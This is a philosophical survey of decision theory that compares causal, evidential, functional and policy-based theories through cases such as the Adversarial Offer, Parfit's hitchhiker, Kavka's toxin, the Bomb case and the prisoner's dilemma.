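A defender of CDT may object, as Schwarz does about Newcomb's problem, that the critic has assumed EDT by weighting the predictions by their probability given the purchase. But comparing people who face the same boxes, as Schwarz does, doesn't help the buyer. Suppose the seller always expects a purchase and buyers split evenly between the boxes. Of the CDT followers who face an empty box 1 and a full box 2, three in four buy box 1. As a group, these buyers lose an average of 25 cents each, while anyone who declines the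 same boxes loses nothing. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem could say that she got more from her boxes than a one-boxer would have, but most of these buyers would have done better by buying nothing.

Declining is awkward too, because someone who is sure he will decline should think that both boxes are probably full and that he is passing up $2.

### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

Since the two theories disagree about how to calculate an expected loss, Oesterheld and Conitzer also look for a sure loss. The seller could let the buyer return his box for a small fee once he regrets buying it, but a buyer who foresaw this would not buy a box. So the seller asks for the fee first, as in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's money pump.

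The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. He knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and he can't bind himself not to. On Monday he can only predict Tuesday's purchase, so under CDT he uses the probability that a box is full given that he buys it, which is 25 per cent. His expected loss is $0.25 if the sale goes ahead and $0.20 if he cancels it, so he pays to cancel.

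He is 20 cents poorer whatever the boxes contain, and refusing on both days would have cost him nothing. The loss is certain even though the seller is wrong a quarter of the time, because she collects the fee before anyone opens a box. Her accuracy matters only because it makes him expect to lose more on Tuesday than the fee. She doesn't need to predict whether he will pay, and she doesn't need to know more than he does, since someone else could make the prediction and give her the boxes closed.

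The trouble seems to come from Tuesday's choice, because a person who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

A defender of CDT can reply differently in the two versions to premise 2 of the argument from predictable loss, which requires a foreseeable loss and an available alternative. In the one-day version, the agent can certainly decline, but the loss is only expected, and only according to probabilities that CDT doesn't use when the agent chooses. In the two-day version, the agent can use CDT to predict the loss on Monday. But the free alternative requires the agent to decline on Tuesday, and a defender can say that this isn't up to the agent on Monday.

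### Whether anyone could run the scheme

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance. This weakens what would be the most convincing defence of CDT, that nobody can predict its followers well enough. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, she can put $2.02 in a box instead of $3. The buyer will still value at least one box's contents at $1.01 or more, so he will buy. On average he gets 0.49 × $2.02, or about 99 cents, for his dollar.

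People are often this predictable even when it makes them lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's earlier moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A seller who meets a buyer only once has less evidence to base a prediction on. But if the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its code, she can run a copy to see which box it will buy.

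If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin, and the seller couldn't foresee the result, the buyer would find money at least half the time and gain at least 50 cents on average. But CDT never gives him a reason to prefer the coin, because by his own credences tossing it is worth the average of the two boxes, which can't be more than the value of the box he thinks likelier to be full. He might toss it to break a tie, but he could just as well choose alphabetically. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it, since that may only solve a different problem.

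The seller can also make the coin useless. Suppose she empties both boxes if she sees the buyer toss the coin. Tossing it would then cause the boxes to be empty, so CDT advises against tossing, and he has to pick a box himself.

In August 2026 Neal argued that followers of CDT randomise unintentionally in some problems of this kind. In his example, a player takes one or two boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Whenever she settles on a number of boxes, the other number starts to look better. Neal imagines a button that switches her choice, which becomes final at an unknown moment in the last ten minutes. She presses it repeatedly, and her final choice depends on things like fidgeting or a stray thought. Forbidding her to randomise would then amount to forbidding her to use CDT.

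Neal leaves open whether this applies to the Adversarial Offer. Even if it does, the buyer's wavering protects him only if it is completely unpredictable, and a deterministic program's wavering is as predictable as anything else it does. The seller profits if she guesses correctly even slightly more than half the time where the wavering will end.

A defender might instead call the case irrelevant because it falls outside the conditions CDT is meant for. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect few decision theorists to say this, because the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's merits. And if CDT isn't meant for predictable agents, decision theorists still need a theory for such agents.

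### Whether the loss is acceptable

Perhaps the buyer loses money without being irrational. Defenders of CDT can point out that CDT and EDT both change their advice over time in other cases. A follower of CDT would pay to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, and a follower of EDT would pay to do so before looking into transparent boxes. Unless bound, each would later take both boxes.

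Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in those cases something relevant happens in between. The CDT follower loses her influence over the opaque box, and the EDT follower's choice stops being evidence about what is in the boxes. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already made her prediction and the buyer learns nothing overnight. CDT's advice changes only because it treats the purchase differently once it is his present choice.

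They also find it odd to accept Dutch books as an argument for maximising expected utility but not as an argument against CDT. This is a fair complaint against someone who does both, but it doesn't affect Rabinowicz, who denies that being exploitable proves irrationality. A defender of CDT who takes his view still has to explain why it is rational to buy a box in the one-day version, where the agent makes only one choice.

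### Amending causal decision theory

Some causal theorists would also require an option to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best, by CDT's standard, on the supposition that one has chosen it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem because it dominates one-boxing. No option is ratifiable in the Adversarial Offer. If the buyer supposes that he has chosen box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he supposes that he has declined, both boxes look full, so buying one looks better.

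Tossing an unpredictable coin would give the causal decision theorist a ratifiable option, but the seller can remove that option by leaving both boxes empty whenever she expects him to toss one. If he supposes that he will toss the coin, he would rather keep his dollar.

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) doesn't require ratifiability, and thinks people can rationally choose something they know they will regret. Joyce argues that critics apply CDT too early. A blackjack player with a face-down card could estimate her chances without looking at it, but it would be silly to act on that estimate when looking is free. Similarly, people should act on CDT's evaluations only when these take account of all the freely available evidence about what their acts are likely to cause, including evidence about their own inclinations.

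If the buyer notices that he is leaning towards box 1, he should become more confident that the seller predicted he would choose it, which makes box 2 look better. As he leans towards box 2, box 1 looks better again. Joyce thinks the buyer should keep deliberating until learning his own inclinations no longer changes his evaluations. At that point, Joyce argued in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), the buyer may choose any act to which he still gives some probability.

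Joyce developed this account for a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. Someone is considering shooting a tyrant but knows that most people who are willing to shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. CDT seems to recommend shooting straight away, which strikes many people as irrational. On Joyce's account, the would-be assassin ends up indifferent between shooting and refraining, so CDT allows either.

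The buyer is less fortunate, because declining always looks at least 50 cents worse than buying one of the boxes. As he deliberates, his credence that he will decline falls to zero, and he ends up indifferent between the boxes. If he thinks that the seller always expects a purchase, he then expects a gain of 50 cents from either box, although he knows that the one he picks will be empty three times in four. Deliberation stops his wavering, but he still pays a dollar for a box worth 75 cents on average.

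Another amendment has the buyer evaluate complete policies. In the two-day version, buying nothing is better than paying the fee whatever the boxes contain, so he will never pay on Monday. But the policy that looks best to him is to buy a box on Tuesday, so he takes an expected loss of 25 cents instead of a certain loss of 20.

It is also unclear when a policy should begin. Suppose a woman decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she has to follow the policy that CDT would have chosen before her first decision, she takes one box, because she made the peppermint decision before the scan. Without that decision, her first would come after the scan, and she would take both boxes.

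A more promising amendment gives up exact credences. Borchert (2023) argues in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* that evidence can support an exact conditional credence without supporting an exact unconditional one. Imagine a box that holds three blue balls, one of them with a red spot, and an unknown assortment of others. The chance that a ball drawn from the box has a red spot, given that it is blue, is 1/3, but there is no obvious figure for the unconditional chance. Similarly, the buyer knows how likely box 1 is to be full if he buys it, but perhaps not how likely it is to be full unconditionally. CDT needs the second figure, so without it CDT doesn't recommend buying.

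He still needs a decision rule, and he could judge each option by the least favourable credence in his range. If his credence that box 1 is full ranges from 25 to 75 per cent, buying it is worth −25 cents at worst, and the same goes for box 2, so he keeps his dollar. By the same rule he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. His caution doesn't cost him a sure gain, because he can buy only one box. Elga's onlooker could miss a sure $5 by refusing two bets because she was free to accept both.

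### Spencer's two rooms

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer argues from a general principle instead of intuitions about cases. A decision guarantees a sum of money if the agent knows of a particular option that would yield it, and forces a sum if she knows that every option would yield it. According to Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees some sum to one that forces a smaller sum. The idea is that $40 is better than $35, and extra options can't make things worse for someone who is sure to choose well. The principle doesn't apply to people who expect to choose irrationally, since they may have good reason to avoid temptation.

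The case builds on the Frustrater, a problem from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*. An agent may take an envelope that contains $40, or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, that contain $100 between them. How the $100 is divided depends on what a reliable predictor predicted she would take. If it predicted A, the $100 is in B. If it predicted B, the $100 is in A. If it predicted the envelope, each box contains $50. Whatever her credences, the expected values that CDT assigns to the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more. According to CDT, she should therefore take a box rather than the envelope.

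Suppose she must first choose between two rooms. She gets $35 in Room 1 and faces the Frustrater in Room 2. A follower of CDT knows that she would take a box in Room 2, and if the predictor is almost perfect, she expects to find it empty. She therefore chooses Room 1. But she can guarantee herself $40 in Room 2 and can get only $35 in Room 1, so according to the principle a rational agent prefers Room 2. Spencer concludes that CDT is false. Staying out of Room 2 is sensible given what she would do there, but a rational person wouldn't need to protect herself from her own choices.

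*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) rejects the claim that CDT sends the agent to Room 1. It uses a version of CDT that gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring it. Suppose the agent is 50 per cent confident that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, and 25 per cent confident for each box. Box A then gives her a 75 per cent chance of at least $50 and a 25 per cent chance of $100. Its ordinary expected value is $50, but its risk-averse value is 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25. She therefore prefers the envelope, so she can enter Room 2 and collect $40.

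This reply depends on the size of the prizes. If the boxes held $200 in total, the same calculation would give $62.50, and someone who squares her chances would take a box whatever her credences were. She would then have the same reason to choose Room 1 as before. Solomon accepts that risk-averse CDT won't always favour the envelope, and that causal theorists who consider this kind of risk aversion irrational need another answer.

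Causal decision theorists can reject the Guaranteed Principle and say that even a perfectly rational person may need to avoid a choice that she foresees making rationally. They would then also reject premise 3, that no rational pattern of choice is foreseeably worse than an available alternative.

Spencer agrees that a sure loss over two choices doesn't always show irrationality. In a case adapted from Ahmed, an agent takes either an opaque box alone or that box and a transparent one containing $10. The opaque box holds $50 if a predictor expected her to take it alone, and a $50 debt otherwise. She must then either risk $75 to win $25 if the prediction was right, or risk $25 to win $75 if it was wrong. These are her total winnings:

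| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one, bets "right" | +$75 | −$125 |
| Takes one, bets "wrong" | +$25 | +$25 |
| Takes both, bets "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Takes both, bets "wrong" | +$135 | −$65 |

If the predictor is 90 per cent reliable, she will bet "right" whichever theory she follows. Suppose she begins with even credences about the opaque box and knows how she will bet. Under CDT, taking one box then has an expected value of −$25 and taking both has an expected value of −$15. She takes both and is certain to lose $15, when she could have been certain to gain $25. Spencer sees nothing irrational in either choice. Her earlier and later selves assess the possible plans differently, so both can choose well and still produce a bad result.

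Spencer thinks this excuse isn't available in the case of the two rooms. If a follower of CDT considers the two boxes equally likely to hold the $100, both her selves value every plan that goes through Room 2 at $40 or more, so a disagreement between them can't explain why she stays out. But if she acted on these values, she would go into Room 2, take a box and almost always find it empty. She would satisfy the Guaranteed Principle and usually end up $35 poorer than if she had violated it.

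## When it pays to be disposed to act irrationally

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) stays out of Spencer's second room because she knows how she would choose there. She would do better still if she could become someone who chooses differently. In some cases a person would gain enormously from such a change, but she would have to become someone who will later make a sacrifice that, by then, does her no good.

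### A toxin, a desert and an armed robbery

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined an eccentric billionaire who shows a woman a vial of toxin. If she drinks it, she will be painfully ill for a day, with no lasting effects. The billionaire will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in her account hours before the time for drinking, and she can keep it even if she changes her mind and doesn't drink. Kavka ruled out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking. Suppose she values the million at 100 and a day's illness at −10.

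| | Intends at midnight to drink | Doesn't intend to |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 90 | −10 |
| Doesn't drink | 100 | 0 |

In either column she is 10 better off if she doesn't drink. She knows this at midnight, and Kavka concluded that she therefore can't intend to drink, since nobody can intend to do what they are sure they won't do. So she gets 0, while someone willing to drink would have got 90.

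Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after Derek Parfit, has higher stakes. A man is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she is very good at telling whether people mean what they say. In the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, both are perfectly selfish, so she won't rescue him out of pity and he won't pay out of gratitude. Yudkowsky and Soares count his death as a loss of $1,000,000 and suppose the driver is right 99 per cent of the time.

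| | Driver judges him correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges him (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Would keep the money | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

The man who pays would do better on average even if the driver predicted his choice correctly only 51 per cent of the time. But once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, so under both CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) it is rational to keep the money. If he knows he will keep it, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him to die.

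Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tells a story based on an answer to armed robbery suggested by the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold. If the man opens it, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, because they could describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber will probably shoot one child to show he is serious. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. The online essay *Rational Irrationality* (2005) quotes the passage in which he reels about the room and tells the robber that he loves his children, "So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, the man says that it is agony and asks him to go on.

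Threats can't influence a man in this state, so the robber's best course is to flee before the police arrive. The man keeps his family and his gold. If he had stayed sane, he would probably have lost his family whatever he did. Taking the drug was therefore an excellent decision, but hardly anyone would say the same of begging a robber to shoot one's children.

### Being rational and making oneself irrational

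Parfit used the robbery to defend the self-interest theory, on which the rational thing for each person to do is whatever would make his own life go best. He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well as a result. The self-interest theory can be indirectly self-defeating, as when a hitchhiker who never acts against his own interests dies in the desert.

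Parfit also gives the everyday example of Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works until she is exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked less, but she could do that only if she cared less about the books. Then she would find her work boring, which would be worse for her than the exhaustion. So she is better off keeping a desire that regularly leads her to act against her own interests.

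According to Parfit, none of this shows the self-interest theory to be false. The theory implies that Kate should keep her desire, the man with the safe should take the drug, and the hitchhiker should become trustworthy if he can. They will then sometimes act irrationally by the theory's standard. But under the theory, people should make their lives go as well as possible, not avoid ever acting irrationally, and becoming irrational is sometimes the way to do that. The theory could even imply that everyone should stop believing it, if believing something else would be better for them.

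This amounts to rejecting premise 3 of the argument from predictable loss, that no rational pattern of choice is foreseeably worse than an available alternative. Keeping the $1,000 is rational on Parfit's view, and people who would keep it foreseeably do much worse than people who wouldn't. The hitchhiker may have made a mistake earlier, if he could have made himself trustworthy and didn't, but he makes no mistake when he keeps the money at the cash machine.

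### Whether a useful disposition makes its acts rational

David Gauthier found it hard to believe that a fully rational person would have reason to wish to be less rational. In his 1986 theory, a straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the best results. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can't read their dispositions perfectly but can do better than guess. Constrained maximisers then get offers that straightforward maximisers don't, as the hitchhiker does if he is willing to pay. Gauthier concluded that constrained maximisation is the rational disposition to have, and that the acts it leads to, such as the hitchhiker's paying, are rational as well.

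Gauthier took a similar view of the toxin. He thought the rational act tomorrow afternoon is the one that makes the woman's life go best among the acts compatible with the intention she sincerely formed. Refusing to drink isn't compatible with that intention, so she can't get the 100 in the table, and the most she can get is 90. Kavka thought she couldn't reach any result in the first column, whereas Gauthier rules out only the one in which she intends to drink and then doesn't.

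Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, uses threats to test the step from rational dispositions to rational acts. Two men share a desert island, and each can see exactly how the other is disposed to act. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats. He tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb that would kill them both. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, so each man has good reason to acquire his disposition. Then, in a careless moment, the first man threatens to explode the bomb unless the second brings him a coconut. By Gauthier's principle, it is rational for the second man to ignore the threat and for the first to carry it out. Both then die, as both could foresee. Parfit grants that it might be better for people to have such dispositions, but denies that this makes it rational to act on them.

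Gauthier had already changed his view by then. In 1994 he proposed that a person should keep a commitment only if she will do better by keeping it than she would have done if she had never made it. The hitchhiker passes this test, since he would have died without his promise and loses only $1,000 by keeping it. The woman with the toxin also passes, since she gets 90 by keeping her commitment and would have got 0 without it. The man with the bomb fails, because carrying out his threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made it.

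The new test gives more sensible answers, but it rules out some useful threats, because a threat won't frighten anyone if everyone knows the man making it won't carry it out once it has failed. It is also unclear why the hitchhiker should compare paying with never having promised. Once he reaches the city, nothing he does can return him to the desert, so he is only choosing whether to lose $1,000.

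### Reasons to keep to a plan

Perhaps the hitchhiker has a reason to pay because he planned to. Edward McClennen, the defender of resolute choice, argued for this on the grounds that resolute people do better. A hitchhiker who predicts his own later choices has to expect that he won't pay, so he must either die or find some costly way to bind himself, such as a lawyer or a locked account. A resolute hitchhiker decides in the desert to pay, and then pays. He needs no such arrangement, and he ends up better off by standards he accepts both in the desert and in the city. McClennen thought a rational person would therefore coordinate with his later self in this way.

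A selfish man at the cash machine can agree with all of this and still ask what he would gain by being resolute now. McClennen could answer that a man who takes this question seriously would never have got the lift. That was a good reason to be resolute in the desert, but it isn't obviously a reason to stay resolute once he has reached the city.

The philosopher Michael Bratman started from the fact that people have limited time and attention. Someone who decides on Monday to travel on Friday can book a room, tell her friends and think about other things. She would lose these benefits if she kept reopening the question, so it is reasonable for her to stick to her plans unless something new comes up. People therefore have a general reason to keep to their plans, including some that aren't quite the best.

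But Bratman didn't think it was a reason to drink the toxin. He proposed that a person tempted to drop a plan should keep to it if she would later be glad she had, and would regret giving in. A dieter who refuses dessert will usually be glad the next morning. The woman who drinks the toxin will regret it, because she will spend a day in pain knowing the money was already hers. By this test, a hitchhiker who cares only about himself should keep his $1,000 too.

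Schwarz shows in *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* that judging choices by the best plan can also go wrong. A woman must choose between two doors. Behind the left one is a transparent box that holds $7. Behind the right one are a black box and a white box, and if she goes that way she must take one of them. A psychologist has worked out which one she would take, put $10 in it and left the other empty. The woman has no idea which it is. If she holds the contents fixed, as CDT requires, going right for the black box is worth $5 on average, as is going right for the white one, so the best plan is to go left for $7. But if she went right and chose a box, she would find $10 in it.

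### Theories that choose policies

Meacham points out that on theories like McClennen's and Bratman's, a person must have made a plan before it can bind her. A hitchhiker who fell asleep in the back of the car without having planned anything would have no plan to keep to. Meacham's own cohesive decision theory doesn't require an earlier plan, willpower or foresight. A person follows the policy that was best by her initial credences and utilities, whether or not she ever thought about it.

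A hitchhiker who follows the theory compares the policy of paying on arrival, worth −$10,990, with the policy of keeping the money, worth −$990,000. He chooses to pay even once he knows he is safe, because he evaluates both policies as if he didn't yet know it.

Several people have objected to Meacham that a person should act on her current credences, not her initial ones. Meacham replies that a person who chooses a policy by her initial credences still takes account of what she has learned, since the policy specifies what to do in response to each thing she might learn. And if the objection is that a reasonable act is one that maximises expected utility by her current credences, it assumes the theory in dispute. A more practical difficulty is deciding which credences are the initial ones. The first she ever had seem an arbitrary choice. Meacham finds it more attractive to use the credences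 she ought to have if she had no evidence, in which case the hitchhiker must work out which policy would look best to someone who had not yet learned anything about the world.

Functional decision theory (FDT) leads to the same choice for a different reason. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent and a good predictor are related in this way, which they call subjunctive dependence, because the predictor has worked out where the agent's reasoning leads. An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure had a different output, and she imagines everything that depends on that output changing too, including other people's predictions of it.

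At the cash machine, the hitchhiker supposes that his decision procedure outputs "keep the money" once he reaches the city. The driver would probably have foreseen this and left him to die in the desert, so he pays. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the million usually goes to people willing to leave a visible $1,000 behind. Many philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from the vivid picture of dying in the desert or the thought of betraying a rescuer.

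The two theories have different implications if the driver has some other way of judging him. This table follows from their definitions, assuming that his initial credences include nothing about his nationality.

| How the driver judges him | CDT or EDT | Cohesive theory, causal version | Cohesive theory, evidential version | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads his character in his face | keeps the money | pays | pays | pays |
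| Someone simulated his reasoning before he was born | keeps the money | keeps the money | pays | pays |
| She knows only that most of his compatriots pay | keeps the money | keeps the money | pays | keeps the money |

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present a simple learning program that keeps track of possibilities it has ruled out, which ordinary learning programs discard. It adds what it would have earned in those possibilities to its running score, so that its later choices fit the policy that looked best at the start. The program finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem.

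### Taking the box with the bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks FDT leads people to take losses far worse than those it prevents. In his *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it, she will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note explaining that it expected her to take Right and therefore put a bomb in Left.

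Under CDT and EDT, she pays $100 and lives. Under FDT, she compares policies. A policy of taking Right almost certainly costs her $100. If her policy is to take Left even after reading such a note, there is almost certainly no bomb and she loses nothing, but she has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. Unless she would rather lose a hundred trillion trillion dollars than burn, taking Left is the better policy, so she takes Left even though she can see the bomb.

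MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If a person is certain what each option would bring her, she should take the one that brings her the most. A follower of FDT who looks at the bomb knows that taking Left will kill her and that taking Right won't, so her loss is certain and she foresees it. An advocate of FDT who rejects CDT because of the hitchhiker's death has to explain why this follower's death isn't also a reason to reject FDT.

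Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, adds a case in which knowingly taking a loss is common. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those it expects to cut off one of their own legs, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years after waking. It is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Under FDT, a man who has been awake for thirty years should cut off his leg. The hitchhiker similarly pays $1,000 for a rescue that has already happened, but losing a leg is worse than losing $1,000.

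Some defenders compare the woman with the bomb to a gambler who accepts an excellent bet, loses despite odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, and then complains that the bet was irrational. But unlike the gambler, who can't take back his stake, the woman can still take the other box.

Others think that MacAskill's description is incomplete. One commenter asked what the simulated woman sees. If she sees no bomb, she will sensibly take Left, and the real woman can infer from the bomb that the predictor made a mistake. A policy can then prescribe Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one, and surviving costs her nothing. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied, 2026) supplies the missing detail by making the boxes transparent and having the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a bomb. It also replaces the $100 with a glitter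 bomb that would take hours to clean up. FDT still favours Left in this version.

Abram Demski, who works on such theories, replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how people come to face it. The description of the Bomb case implies that nearly everyone willing to take Left finds it empty. Demski would therefore judge the woman's policy by its average result across everything that might have happened, as estimated before she saw the bomb.

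MacAskill had asked why anyone should care about that average. Suppose a man used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. His earlier estimate favors avocado, but he should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that, even by the earlier estimate, the best policy is to eat whichever he turns out to prefer. This answer works for the man but not for the woman. What the man learns about his tastes changes which policy serves him best, and following that policy never hurts him, whereas the woman learns that following her policy will kill her.

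### Whether FDT gives definite advice

Critics also doubt that FDT has clear implications. Its followers have to consider what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, although it could not have. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which is based on his review of the paper for a journal, notes that mathematicians accept that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Supposing a different output would therefore imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no account of how to reason about such suppositions, and regard this as the main open problem for their theory.

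It can also be unclear whether two things are running the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different things if they use it as we do. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which is true. Most predictors, moreover, wouldn't run anyone's procedure at all. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, a predictor can do well by asking where people come from. In that case FDT recommends taking both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for the theory.

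According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), one-boxing must be correct once we assume that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. But MacAskill and Schwarz find that very assumption obscure.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) offers a version of FDT that avoids impossible suppositions. Two processes count as equivalent if relabelling their inputs and outputs turns one into the other, so the two calculators are equivalent. An agent looks for such an equivalence between her own choices and something else in the world, and acts on it only if she can confirm it and gain from it. If she finds none, she follows CDT. A Scot who learns that the predictor looks only at nationality should therefore take both boxes, and will get $1,001,000. This version is more usable but leaves much to judgement. For example,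 an agent whose brother reasons somewhat as she does must still decide how much similarity is enough.

### Judging the policy or the act

According to Schwarz, whether followers of FDT do better depends on whom we compare. Suppose a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the man is certain that he will never face anything similar again. If he follows FDT, he refuses, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the man can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. Among people who are blackmailed, those who pay do far better, but people who would refuse may do better over their whole lives because they are seldom blackmailed.

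Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to count this second advantage, as long as it comes from the agent's own disposition. But followers of FDT also consider what would be true if the theory gave different advice to everyone who uses it. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So he has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT in his place would have a much better life.

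There may be easier ways to get the benefits. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse the blackmailer even if he follows CDT, and a hitchhiker who hates breaking promises will pay the driver. To design an agent that succeeds in the actual world, Schwarz would give it CDT and make it care about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. This is good advice for a designer, but it doesn't help a hitchhiker who reaches the city without such feelings and wants to know whether to pay.

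MacAskill would use CDT to assess characters and rules as well as acts. The best character for the hitchhiker is one that leads him to pay, but the best act once he is in the city is to keep the money. This is close to Parfit's position, though MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because nothing is both rational and irrational. On this view, it is rational to have the character but irrational to perform the act of paying.

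Schmied suggests that followers of CDT could accept nearly everything that FDT recommends without calling it rational. They would commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. How far that commitment should extend would be a question outside decision theory, about how best to "force our future selves to be irrational". The hitchhiker would pay because he had made the commitment before he went into the desert. Schmied thinks people can commit themselves just by resolving to, much as someone can get up early because she decided to the night before.

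Kavka's puzzle gives some reason for doubt. The woman with the vial would gladly make such a commitment at midnight, but she can't see why she would honour it in the afternoon, whereas someone who gets up early usually has a reason to be up. In a discussion of Newcomb's problem, Schwarz also stresses the difference between binding oneself and deciding. A person who has truly bound herself will carry out the plan automatically. If the hitchhiker pays automatically, he isn't making a choice that a theory of rational choice could assess, but if he can still decide, he needs a reason to pay.

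According to *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, critics of FDT assess the single situation while its defenders assess the policy, and the word "rational" doesn't determine which of them is right. Suppose an extortionist encrypts a company's files only if he expects the company to pay a ransom, and loses money if it refuses. A company that never pays will rarely be attacked, but if the extortionist wrongly expects it to pay, it will lose files it could have bought back cheaply. The Bomb case has the same structure. A reader commenting on the essay argues that never paying can be the rational policy even if paying is the rational act once the files are locked, provided that paying doesn't invite further attacks. On this view, FDT describes which policy is rational and CDT describes which act is, so the two theories are compatible.

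If so, the hitchhiker's death shows that keeping the money is a bad policy, but a defender of CDT can accept that and still hold that keeping the money is the rational act. To refute CDT, the argument from predictable loss would also have to show that a person should follow the best policy even when departing from it would be better for her. One reader of Schmied's essays thinks this can't be shown, and that the rational procedure to adopt doesn't always lead to the rational act. Schmied replied that the act this procedure leads to is itself correct, even though it looks irrational in the situation, but that defenders of FDT haven't properly explained why.

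## Groups in which everyone chooses well and everyone does worse

The hitchhiker dies because the driver can predict what he would do later. People in a group can do badly even if nobody predicts what anyone else will do, because each makes the choice that is best for herself. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

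### Two prisoners and ten neighbours

Police question two suspects separately about a crime they committed together. Each cares only about the length of his own sentence, and neither's choice affects the other's. Parfit uses these sentences:

| | You confess | You stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| I confess | 10 years each | I go free, you get 12 years |
| I stay silent | I get 12 years, you go free | 2 years each |

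Confessing saves me two years whatever you do, since I get 10 instead of 12 if you confess and none instead of 2 if you don't. It therefore dominates staying silent. The same is true for you, so we both confess and serve 10 years each, when we could have served 2 each by staying silent.

Parfit thinks that pure two-person cases are rare, because people usually meet again and can repay each other. Cases with many people are common, because what one person does seldom affects what most of the others do. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, adapts a ten-person case from the political scientist Russell Hardin. Each of ten neighbours can pay $5 for one unit of something they all share, such as street lighting, and each unit is worth $1 to every neighbour. This is what one of them gains or loses overall:

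| Number of others who pay | 0 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays | −$4 | +$1 | +$5 |
| She doesn't pay | $0 | +$5 | +$9 |

She is always $4 better off if she doesn't pay. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays and nobody gains anything, although each would have gained $5 if they had all paid.

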